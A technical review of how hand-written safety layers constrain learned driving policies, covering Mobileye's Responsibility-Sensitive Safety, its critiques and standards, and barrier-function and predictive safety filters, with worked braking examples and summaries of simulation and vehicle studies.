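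*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) divides the driving policy into two parts. The first is a neural network that receives the lane geometry and the position, speed and heading of every car within 100 m. It outputs "desires": a target speed, a lateral position on the road and a label for each nearby vehicle. The label is "give way", "take way" (go first) or "offset" (keep clear of that vehicle's path). The second is a planner, an ordinary optimisation program that turns the desires into a trajectory.

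Mobileye's example is a double merge, where two streams of traffic join for about 100 m and some cars from each side have to cross to the other. The network sets the lateral position in half-lane steps, so it can aim for the line between two lanes when the car has to push its way in. The planner then compares trajectories one second long, penalising each one more the further it departs from the desired speed and position. For a vehicle labelled "give way", it adds a penalty unless the car reaches the point where the paths cross at least half a second after that vehicle.

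The planner can balance these costs against each other, but every trajectory must stay on the roadway and must not come close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. If the network wrongly decides to go ahead of a car that is not slowing, the planner must reject every trajectory that would come too close to that car. On the five-level scale in the first section, the network chooses among manoeuvres and never outputs a path or a steering angle.

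The network first imitated human drivers and then practised in simulation against other learned drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used proprietary software and call the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. They published videos but no rates of collisions or successful merges.

The paper's example constraints also allow a trajectory that is clear for its whole length but ends too close to an obstacle for the car to stop. At 16 m/s, the speed in the paper's example, a car covers 16 m in the planned second but needs 32 m to stop at 4 m/s². The constraints also rely on predicting what other drivers will do.

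### Why a large penalty for crashing is not enough

The 2016 paper argues that a simpler design, in which the network learns everything and is penalised heavily for crashing, fails when crashes are rare. Suppose each attempt at a manoeuvre earns a reward between −1 and 1, or −*r* if it ends in a crash. If crashes have probability *p*, they lower the average reward by *p* × *r*.

If the probability of a crash, *p*, is one in a million per attempt and the penalty is 1,000, crashes lower the expected reward by only 0.001 per attempt. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and reckless driving completes the merge one percentage point more often. Recklessness then raises the expected reward by 0.02, so training will favor it. For crashes to matter as much as ordinary success and failure, the penalty must be on the order of 1/*p*, or one million.

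Such a penalty makes the reward extremely noisy. For large *r*, its variance is approximately

Var(*R*) ≈ *p* × *r*²

and with *r* = 1/*p* this equals 1/*p*. In the example the variance is about one million, so the standard deviation is about 1,000, while nearly every attempt earns between −1 and 1. To estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs 1,000,000 / 0.1² = 100 million attempts. Without the crash penalty, 100 attempts would be enough. Each attempt at the double merge lasts about 25 seconds, so 100 million of them amount to some 80 years of driving. A large simulator could supply that, but the learner needs a fresh estimate each time the policy changes, and for *p* = one in a billion each estimate takes a thousand times as many attempts.

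The argument applies to a reward that penalises only crashes. A designer can make the signal much less noisy by also penalising frequent warning signs, such as following too closely. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* that this still doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps its distance at every moment. Their method removes forbidden actions from the learner's choices during training. Mobileye puts the constraints outside the learning, and it proposed specific constraints a year after the merging paper.

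### The safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts with the difficulty of proving safety by driving. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a developer would need a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

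Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It has five rules:

1. A car must not run into the vehicle ahead of it.
2. It must leave enough room when it moves in front of another vehicle.
3. Having priority does not entitle it to drive into somebody who fails to yield.
4. It must take extra care where something blocks its view.
5. It must prevent any collision it can, provided that this does not lead to a different one.

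For the first rule, the minimum safe distance behind another car travelling in the same direction is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ that of the car ahead. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car brakes, and *a* is the most it may accelerate during that delay. The rear car then brakes at *b*₁ or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than *b*₂.

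Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*₁ = 4 m/s² and *b*₂ = 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ρ | Distance at the current speed before braking starts | 10 m |
| ½*a*ρ² | Extra distance if the rear car is accelerating at the time | 0.25 m |
| (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*₁) | Distance to stop from the resulting 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
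| *v*₂² / (2*b*₂) | Distance the car ahead covers while stopping, subtracted | 25 m |

The safe distance is 40.4 m, or about two seconds of travel.

### The proper response and what the proof assumes

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at *b*₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

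The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts from the fact that the gap between two cars must become unsafe before they can collide. At that moment the gap equals the safe distance, which is just long enough for the rear car to stop behind the front car even in the worst case the formula allows. The proper response therefore ends with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped without a collision. The same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to the safe distance.

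RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the response depends on which distance was safe last. If one car is following another and the gap becomes too short, the follower must brake. If a car in the next lane moves across when it is already too close lengthwise, it must stop moving sideways. The driver it cuts off is not to blame, but rule five still requires that driver to avoid the collision if they can do so without causing another.

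Each nearby vehicle adds a bound on the car's acceleration, and the car stays within the strictest one. Unlike a fixed command limit, these bounds change with the traffic. They do not depend on how the policy works, so a separate program can apply them to a neural network's decisions as easily as to those of hand-written code.

The guarantee assumes that the car ahead does not brake harder than *b*₂ or roll backwards. It also assumes that the rear car responds within ρ, achieves *b*₁ on the road it is on, and has measured the gap and both speeds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every road user follows the rules, a result they call "utopia". They also prove that if only one car follows them, it will not cause a collision, though others may still hit it.

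The rules do not always assign blame clearly. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The car behind may have kept a safe distance from the car it could see and still hit the stationary one. The swerving driver broke the rules but was not in the crash, so neither party to the collision is clearly responsible.

### When the measurements are wrong

The rules depend on the accuracy of the data they receive. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lists errors in position and object recognition as a problem for RSS and names neural networks as a major source of them. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software often predicted that the woman would stay where she was. A distance rule using that prediction would have detected no sideways approach and would have been unlikely to trigger braking.

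For redundancy, Mobileye wants at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, so that a dangerous error requires both to fail together. If each fails in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore claim that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate the sensing. But if fog or low sun causes one in every hundred failures to involve both subsystems, they will fail together about once in three million hours.

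Extra sensors can also make a car brake unnecessarily, a problem Uber knew well. In a January 2025 talk, reported in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Shashua said that unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely if any one of three sensors can trigger the brakes. A majority vote would reduce false alarms, but it does not work for decisions with more than two possible answers. Mobileye combines the subsystems using a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, which is meant to ensure that the car makes a dangerous error only if at least two of them are wrong.

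Other researchers have tried to build perception uncertainty into the rules. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a variant of RSS, called PURSS, that compares the actions RSS would allow given the car's own perception with those it would allow given a more accurate reference. Any action allowed only under the car's own perception is a potential hazard. Developers can use this comparison to see which perception errors matter, since many errors don't change which actions are allowed.

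### Who chooses the numbers

The safe distance depends as much on the parameters as on the measurements. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which increases the safe distance in the example from 40 m to 55 m.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the limits of this approach. At 25 m/s, the safe following distance ranges from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor grip, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface. Always using the worst-case distance would make the car useless in ordinary traffic, but using a typical distance would make the safety proof invalid on ice. The car also cannot know exactly how much grip its tyres have or how well the car ahead can brake.

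They also found that the formula can miss a collision that occurs while both cars are still moving. If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs less road to stop. But the front car starts to slow first. The rear car closes the gap by 0.75 m during the response time and by another 1.1 m while it brakes, until its speed has fallen to that of the car ahead. If the gap was less than 1.9 m at the start, the cars collide. The original proof is not wrong, because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the one ahead, but a real rear car can easily brake harder. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula.

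To handle the wide range of distances, they propose dividing road conditions into many small categories, each with its own parameters. The car would estimate which category applies and switch to a more cautious one when, for example, it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof would hold within each category, but it would be uncertain whether the car had chosen the right one. They concede most of the objection, though their work is not an independent review, because Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded it and employed Weast.

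Mobileye replied in 2017 that regulators should set the parameters, since these values determine what drivers may assume about one another. The engineering society IEEE took up part of this task. In April 2022 it published IEEE 2846, a standard that defines a minimum set of assumptions and scenarios that developers must consider when building safety models for automated driving, according to IEEE (2022). The standard covers safety-related models in general, so a developer can follow it without adopting RSS. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find suitable values for the assumptions, according to IEEE (2025). The choice of values is therefore still largely up to the developer.

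Weast chaired the working group for more than two years. When he stepped down in 2022, Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary, according to IEEE's June status report. So competitors were willing to agree on which assumptions a model needs, even if they did not use Mobileye's.

*SafeCast* (2025) instead infers the parameters from how vehicles in recorded traffic accelerate and brake, to make the rules less cautious than fixed thresholds would. But people often follow too closely, and parameters fitted to their behaviour could allow this.

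### Caution in dense traffic

Long gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. With a gap of 40.4 m and cars 4.5 m long, one lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,600 cars an hour, while busy motorway lanes often carry 2,000 or more. Assuming the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² shortens the gap to 22 m and raises the lane's capacity to about 2,700 cars an hour. The shorter gap is safe only if the car can brake that hard, which a wet road may prevent.

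Mobileye has always treated this as a trade-off. If *b*₂ were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want a car to guard only against reasonable mistakes by others.

In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019) also propose a braking system for cars with human drivers. They note that automatic emergency braking normally waits until a collision is less than two seconds away, because a false alarm at full braking is dangerous. Their system would start braking as soon as the distance became unsafe, but with limited jerk. A false alarm would then cause only a mild slowdown, so engineers could make the system more sensitive and let it operate at motorway speeds.

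But gentle braking has to start earlier. With the example's speeds and braking values but no response time, the safe distance is 25 m if the brakes reach full force at once. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³ it is 33 m, and at a very gentle 1 m/s³ it is 62 m. The system would either intervene often or have to allow enough jerk for passengers to feel. Mobileye estimated that the system could eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but it based this forecast on what existing sensors could detect, not on a trial.

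### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

RSS is a test of whether a car behaved properly, not of how badly somebody gets hurt. In one example from the 2017 paper, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car "is not responsible" for hitting them. The same reasoning lets a car pass parked vehicles on the assumption that no child will run out from between them.

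Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Koopman and colleagues point out, traffic would never move if cars had to allow for a child running out from behind every parked car. They would adjust the assumption to the evidence, so that a car slows a little when children are nearby and almost stops when a ball rolls into the street. Mobileye likewise allows different assumptions for different places, and in its 2019 paper it suggests using map data to identify school zones.

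Its main reply to the charge that RSS is only about blame is rule five, under which a car must avoid a collision if it safely can, even when somebody else caused the danger. The formal version applies only if a manoeuvre can avoid the collision completely. Suppose a person steps out against a red light 15 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the car responds after half a second. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the person at 11.3 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to 8.0 m/s and halve the kinetic energy, but RSS treats the car as blameless in both cases.

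Uber's third rule had a similar flaw, since it prevented hard braking when the car could not avoid the collision entirely. RSS does not forbid harder braking, so a manufacturer can add emergency braking to reduce the force of an impact, but a car can satisfy the formal rules without it.

Whether anyone is to blame for a crash is also partly a social choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving, and notes that societies draw the line between the two differently. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) still uses the RSS definitions to decide which party was responsible for a simulated collision, so that testers can concentrate on failures by the automated car. It does not assume that real drivers will follow the rules exactly.

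### Proofs and simulations

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides an outside check of the mathematics. It rewrites RSS for KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. It proves that the rules for following another car prevent collisions, then converts the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. In simulation, monitors compared the cars' movements with the model and reported any disagreement. This greatly reduces the chance of a hidden error in the proof or in the translation to code. Only road data can show how often real traffic breaks the proof's assumptions.

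*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a related design that does not use RSS. A hand-written fallback layer replaces the learned planner's trajectory if, for instance, it leaves the road, meets another vehicle's predicted path or requires impossible steering. The developers measured the layer's effect by running the same system in simulation with and without it.

| Measure | Change with the fallback layer on |
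|---|---|
| Collisions | 95% fewer |
| Close calls | 40% fewer |
| Uncomfortable braking | 92% less |
| Passive driving | 29.5% more |

With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero even with less mature versions of the network. This supports Mobileye's argument for keeping constraints outside the learned part. The increase in passive driving also confirms that such constraints make a car more hesitant. But the developers tested their own system, and the layer relied on predictions of other vehicles' paths, which are harder to get right in real traffic.

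### The rules beside newer learned planners

Mobileye has kept this division as its networks have grown. Its July 2025 post *Compound AI* describes a system of separate learned and hand-written components, in which RSS supplies "core safety principles that don't need to be learned". The company again bases its argument on variance, now in the broader sense that a model with more built-in structure is less likely to fail in situations missing from its training data. A 2026 page, *Driving the physical AI evolution*, lists "mathematical safety models" and "learned driving policy" as separate parts of one system. Neither source explains how often the rules overrule the learned policy on the road.

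RSS's own definitions separate responsible from irresponsible behaviour under chosen assumptions. A car can obey RSS and still take the wrong exit, block a junction or hit a person it could have hit more slowly. Mobileye's claim in an investor presentation that RSS "separates correct from incorrect" is therefore bolder than those definitions support.

Mobileye has since added a slower layer that interprets unusual scenes. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that this layer, Slow Think, cannot issue steering or braking commands. It can make the driving policy more cautious, for example by discouraging overtaking, while the planner keeps calculating trajectories in real time. Shashua does not class the layer as safety-critical. An error in it could leave the car too cautious or not cautious enough, but the faster system would still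 have to keep the car at a safe distance.

According to Mobileye's *AV Safety* page, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4 in May 2026. Certification of an approach is a different kind of evidence from crash rates of driverless cars.

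## Safety filters: correcting a learned command with the smallest change

Mobileye's rules limit a car's acceleration, and a hand-written planner then chooses a trajectory within those limits. When a policy outputs steering and acceleration directly, no such planner follows it, but a safety filter can apply similar limits to its commands.

At every time step, the filter calculates the nearest safe command:

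minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to *u* keeping the car in a safe set

Here *u*₀ is the command the policy proposes and *u* is the command the filter sends on. A command usually has two parts, steering and acceleration, which have different units, so engineers have to decide how much a change in one counts against a change in the other. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) describes a filter for simulated traffic that weights a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration the same as a change of 0.32 radians per second in steering rate. With other weights, the nearest safe command could be to swerve in a situation where this filter would brake.

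### The safe set and the barrier function

The safe set contains only states from which the car can avoid a collision for as long as it drives, using the steering and braking it has. A car travelling at 20 m/s toward a wall one metre away is outside the set even before it crashes, because no command can prevent the collision. The set is forward invariant under a controller if the controller never lets the car leave the set once it is inside.

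A barrier function, *h*, gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, state the usual condition on it, which is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so *h* never becomes negative.

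### A stopped lorry 50 m ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at *v* = 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry *d* = 50 m away, and can brake at *b* = 6 m/s². A suitable barrier function is

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*)

The second term is the distance the car needs to stop, which is 33.3 m. So *h* is 16.7 m, the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully now.

If the car accelerates at *a*, the distance to the lorry shrinks at a rate *v* and the stopping distance grows at a rate *va*/*b*. This gives

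d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*

Substituting this into the condition and solving for *a* gives the limit on acceleration:

*a* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

Suppose the policy has not noticed the lorry and proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| γ (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration | Command the filter sends | Distance at which a car holding 20 m/s must start to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.5 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² | 73 m |
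| 1 | −1.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² | 53 m |
| 2 | +4.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s², unchanged | 43 m |

All three settings prevent the collision if the model is correct. With a low γ, the car starts braking early and gently, but it also slows for a lorry that might have moved off in time. A high γ gives the policy more freedom, but the filter brakes later and so has to brake more sharply.

At the edge of the safe set, where *h* = 0, the formula requires *a* ≤ −*b* for every γ, which is full braking and always within the car's ability. But the example assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. If a jerk cap like Uber's acted on the filter's output, the car would reach full braking later than the filter had calculated and could hit the lorry. The filter's model therefore has to include every limit that acts on the filter's output.

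### When no command satisfies the condition

A badly chosen barrier function can fail even if the filter measures everything correctly. Suppose an engineer uses the distance alone, *h* = *d*. The condition becomes *v* ≤ γ*d*, which does not contain the acceleration. With γ = 1, the filter does nothing until the lorry is 20 m away, but the car needs 33 m to stop. The optimisation then has no solution, and the guarantee no longer holds.

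For one obstacle on a straight road, including the stopping distance solves the problem. In a roundabout, the car must also stay in its lane while other vehicles merge, and no simple formula covers all these requirements. Xu and colleagues point out that no general method produces a valid barrier function for a vehicle with limited steering and braking. Engineers therefore often use a plausible candidate without proof that the filter will always find a permitted command.

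A predictive filter calculates a backup manoeuvre directly, so it doesn't need such a formula. It predicts where the car will be after the proposed command, then searches for a manoeuvre from there that keeps the car on the road and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. If one exists, the filter passes the command. Otherwise it looks for the nearest command that leaves such a manoeuvre available. As long as the filter's predictions are right, a backup is always available at the next step, because the car can follow the rest of the previous one. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

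Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, used this method to keep a racing car on its track. Their filter includes a model of tyre forces, since a racing car drives close to the limit of its grip. Each backup manoeuvre must end near the centreline, in a state from which a simple controller can follow the track. They ran the filter on a real remote-controlled miniature car, driven either by a human or by a neural network trained by imitation.

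A fixed backup manoeuvre simplifies the search for a safe command. In a racing example from *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), the filter tries 57 commands around the proposed one. It counts a command as safe if braking and steering towards the centreline afterwards would keep the car on the track for 15 time steps.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the backup manoeuvre matters. They tested 11 filters, including some variants of their own, on ten learned policies that often collided. The tests simulated a roundabout with 16 vehicles and a junction with 12, with 60 one-minute runs per filter.

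| Arrangement | Collisions per km |
|---|---|
| No filter | 1.39 |
| Five filters that check only the next step | 0.25 to 1.22 |
| Six filters that check a backup manoeuvre | 0 |

Every collision with a next-step filter followed a step at which no permitted command satisfied the filter's condition. One of these filters used the same vehicle and road geometry as the team's collision-free filter, so checking only the next step caused its collisions.

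In the comparison, the benefit of small corrections was fewer abrupt stops. The simplest of the six collision-free filters makes no small corrections and switches the vehicle to the braking manoeuvre whenever a command fails the check, which happened 66 times per 1,000 vehicle steps. The team's own filter needed the full manoeuvre only 3 times per 1,000 steps. Both filters prevented all collisions and let about the same number of vehicles through.

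### A real car with a human at the wheel

Dallas and colleagues, at the Toyota Research Institute, tested their filter on a full-size drive-by-wire car with a motor at each wheel. The commands it filtered came from a human driver, not a learned policy. On a closed course, the driver tried to race around an oval with 20 m straights and bends of 12 m radius, while the filter had to keep the car within 3 m of the centreline.

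The car reached 13.5 m/s on the straights. Taking a bend of 12 m radius at that speed would require a lateral acceleration of 15 m/s², well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The filter began cutting the driver's torque request before the bends, by more than 1,200 Nm. The car entered them at 9.7 m/s, which requires about 8 m/s². Near the track edge, the filter changed the driver's steering request by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) at the road wheels. The car stayed on the track. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

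A correction of 34 degrees is most of this car's steering range. A fixed command limit tight enough for a motorway would block it, so engineers who use both a safety filter and a command limit need a limit that loosens at low speed, as Autoware's does.

The evidence that the filter was necessary is weaker than the evidence that it worked in real time. Dallas and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, and they compare the filtered drive with a simulation, not with an unfiltered drive. For one bend, they fed the driver's recorded steering into a model of the car, and the simulated car left the track. But the driver had chosen that steering while the filter was keeping the real car on the track. Without the filter, the driver would have seen the car running wide and might have turned the wheel further.

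The filter is also partly learned. Calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical as the number of variables in the vehicle model grows, and this model has eight. The team therefore trained a neural network to approximate the barrier function. Errors matter most near the edge of the safe set, but ordinary random sampling produces few examples there. To get more, the researchers used Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory, to calculate trajectories that only just stay on the track.

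They compared networks trained on these examples with networks trained on uniformly sampled points near the track edge, using four networks for each setting. With the smaller network and the shortest training, the new examples reduced the failure rate from 66% to 30%. Longer training reduced it to about 8%, and the advantage of the new examples shrank. The proof that a barrier function keeps a car safe applies only to an exact barrier function, so it does not cover a network that still fails in about 8% of tests.

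### When the road is more slippery than the filter assumes

A filter's calculations depend on how hard the car can brake and turn, and so on tyre grip. Suppose rain reduces the example car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², but the filter still assumes 6. The policy keeps proposing to accelerate at 1 m/s², and the car carries out the filter's commands until they exceed its grip. A step-by-step calculation of the approach gives these impact speeds:

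| Setting | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| No filter | 22.4 m/s |
| γ = 2 | 9.7 m/s |
| γ = 1 | 7.1 m/s |
| γ = 0.5 | 2.6 m/s |

The guarantee fails for all three values of γ, but the strictest setting almost prevents the collision because the car starts braking earlier. Braking earlier makes the car slower on a dry road, but it provides a safety margin when the model is wrong.

In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) tried to provide this margin only where the car needs it. Their filter becomes stricter when the learned policy is less likely to be reliable. To estimate reliability, a second network reconstructs the policy's sensor readings. It reconstructs familiar scenes well, so a large error suggests that the policy's training did not cover the current scene.

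The researchers tested the method in a simulator of F1TENTH cars, a class of small racing cars. The policy converted laser scans into steering and speed commands. It had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, but the test tracks had sharp corners in both directions. The filter's γ is the largest fraction of the remaining clearance that the car may use up in one time step, so 0.08 is strict and 0.55 is permissive. This differs from the meaning of γ in the lorry example. The researchers then lowered the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. Each method drove 60 laps at each friction level.

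| Method | Crashes, normal grip | Average lap, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Average lap, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | None completed |
| Always strict (0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varies with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The method combined the strict filter's safety with the permissive filter's speed. However, the strict filter also prevented every crash and was only 0.5 to 1.2 seconds slower per lap. Sixty laps without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below 5% per lap, and laps of the same three tracks are not fully independent tests.

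The second network could not detect the loss of grip, as Borquez and Fisac acknowledge. The filter became strict at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and these happened to be where low grip was most dangerous. If rain fell on a familiar track, the policy's confidence would probably stay high and the filter would stay permissive. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary and want further tests in simulation and on real robots.

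### When perception misses the obstacle

If the car's perception misses the lorry in the example, the filter has no distance from which to calculate *h*, and the command to accelerate passes unchanged, whatever the value of γ. Small position errors can also matter. The filter by Xu and colleagues guarantees only 10 cm between vehicles and 2 cm to the edge of the lane, so an error larger than either margin can use it up.

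*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that relies heavily on the learned driver's own perception. The driver is TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a network that uses cameras, lidar and radar, which the researchers did not retrain. The filter applies five hand-written rules to the objects TFv6 detects, its map of the surroundings and its planned path, and to radar measurements. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed.

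A rule calculates √(2*bd*), the highest speed from which the car can stop before reaching a stationary hazard at distance *d*. Driving below this speed is the same as keeping *h* positive in the lorry example. For moving obstacles, the guard uses a stopping margin based on Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules then limit the throttle or apply the brakes, and cap the steering angle according to speed.

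Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used the Fail2Drive benchmark, which has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard in the same place, but one has familiar objects and the other has unfamiliar objects or arrangements. The team ran each route three times, giving 300 runs on each kind of route.

| Share of routes completed successfully | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with the guard |
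|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of runs to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. Collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%, or from about 14 runs to 10, a difference that could be chance. But the share of runs penalized for driving too slowly rose from 72% to 92%, and more runs timed out. On another benchmark, whose situations TFv6 already handled well, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

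The comparison is not quite direct, because the team ran the guarded version itself but took the success rates for TFv6 alone from a public leaderboard. Both versions used the same network weights and test protocol.

Radar made the guard less dependent on the cameras. In one test, TFv6 accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road. The network had not recognised the wall, but the radar detected a solid object, so the guard braked. In another test, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard could only stop the car, because it can restrict a command but cannot plan a different route. The researchers state that the guard's corrections are safe only if the perception system detects the hazard correctly.

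### Filtering while a policy learns

A filter can also protect a car during training, when a policy makes many mistakes. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a policy to plan a drift, a deliberate slide of the rear tyres through a bend. The policy proposes the curvature of the path and an estimate of tyre grip. A predictive filter corrects the curvature before a conventional model predictive controller calculates the steering and the force at the rear wheels, so the filter does not act on the final commands.

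The team tested the system only in simulation, combining Matlab with the vehicle simulator CarSim. The main test was one 18-second manoeuvre. Adding the filter reduced the learned planner's average sideways error by 26% and its average heading error by 42%. Compared with a conventional planner based on MPC, the filtered planner's errors were 50% and 61% smaller, and it needed less than a third of the computing time.

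But the filter did not keep the car safe throughout training. In early episodes the car drifted so far from its path that the simulation ended the episode, even though the filter was correcting the policy heavily. Two features of the filter's design may explain this. It checks that the car will stay within 1.5 m of its path over the next ten prediction steps, but unlike the filter by Tearle and colleagues, it does not require the prediction to end in a state known to be safe. It also assumes that the car's speed, rate of turn and angle of slide stay constant during the prediction, which is unlikely when the car is losing control.

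Zhou and colleagues suggest that, after enough training, engineers could remove the filter to save computing time. That would leave the policy unprotected in situations its training had not covered. On three new tracks, the filtered policy's average sideways error was two to three times as large as on the training track, though still smaller than the conventional planner's.

Results from Xu and colleagues also support keeping the filter. They continued training their collision-prone policies with the filter active and penalised each policy in proportion to the filter's corrections. No collisions occurred during this training. With the filter then switched off, the policies collided 0.04 times per km, down from 0.89 before, but this is still one collision every 25 km.

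Adding a filter only after training can also put the policy in situations that its training data do not contain. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with simulated robot arms working near a moving object. With no filter, the learned policy completed 91% of its tasks but could hit the object. It completed 4% with a barrier-function filter that pushed the arm off its path, and about 70% with a filter that slowed or stopped the arm along its intended path.

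The same might apply to cars, since a car that brakes in its lane still has a familiar view of the road, while one that swerves may not. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for driving. Braking along the path cannot avoid an obstacle that appears within the car's stopping distance.

### How much the proofs cover

Only one of the four main driving tests above used a real vehicle, and it was the one without a learned policy.

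| Study | Vehicle | Source of the commands | Compared with | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas and colleagues | Real full-size car on a closed course | Human driver | Simulation of the driver's unfiltered commands | Not stated |
| Borquez and Fisac | Simulated small racing car | Learned policy | No filter and two fixed settings | 60 laps per method at each level of grip |
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | Simulated car | Learned policy | The same policy without the guard | 300 on each kind of route |
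| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated drifting car | Learned planner | Conventional planner and unfiltered learned planners | One manoeuvre, plus three new tracks |

Tearle and colleagues combined a safety filter with a learned policy on a physical miniature car, but the filter only had to keep one car between fixed track edges, with no other traffic.

Xu and colleagues prove that their filter always finds a safe command, which is the strongest formal result among these studies. The proof assumes that each vehicle moves exactly as a simple model predicts, that the vehicles start in a state from which they can still avoid a collision, and that all the automated vehicles cooperate and exchange their positions, speeds and routes without delay or error. Ordinary traffic does not meet the last assumption. The model also leaves out tyre slip. The proof covers only the moments at which the filter runs,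 every 0.1 seconds, and a car at the simulated speed limit of 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between them.

Proofs of this kind still help engineers separate mistakes in the filter's logic from errors in its inputs, so they can concentrate their tests on grip, delays and perception. They can then assume weaker braking or enlarge the clearances to allow for the errors they measure. But no fixed margin covers an obstacle that the perception system fails to detect.

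Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that most published work on end-to-end driving offers measured improvements in safety, such as better benchmark scores, rather than formal guarantees. Barrier functions can define safe limits for low-level control, but they are still difficult to apply to a policy that depends on camera images and interacts with many other road users.

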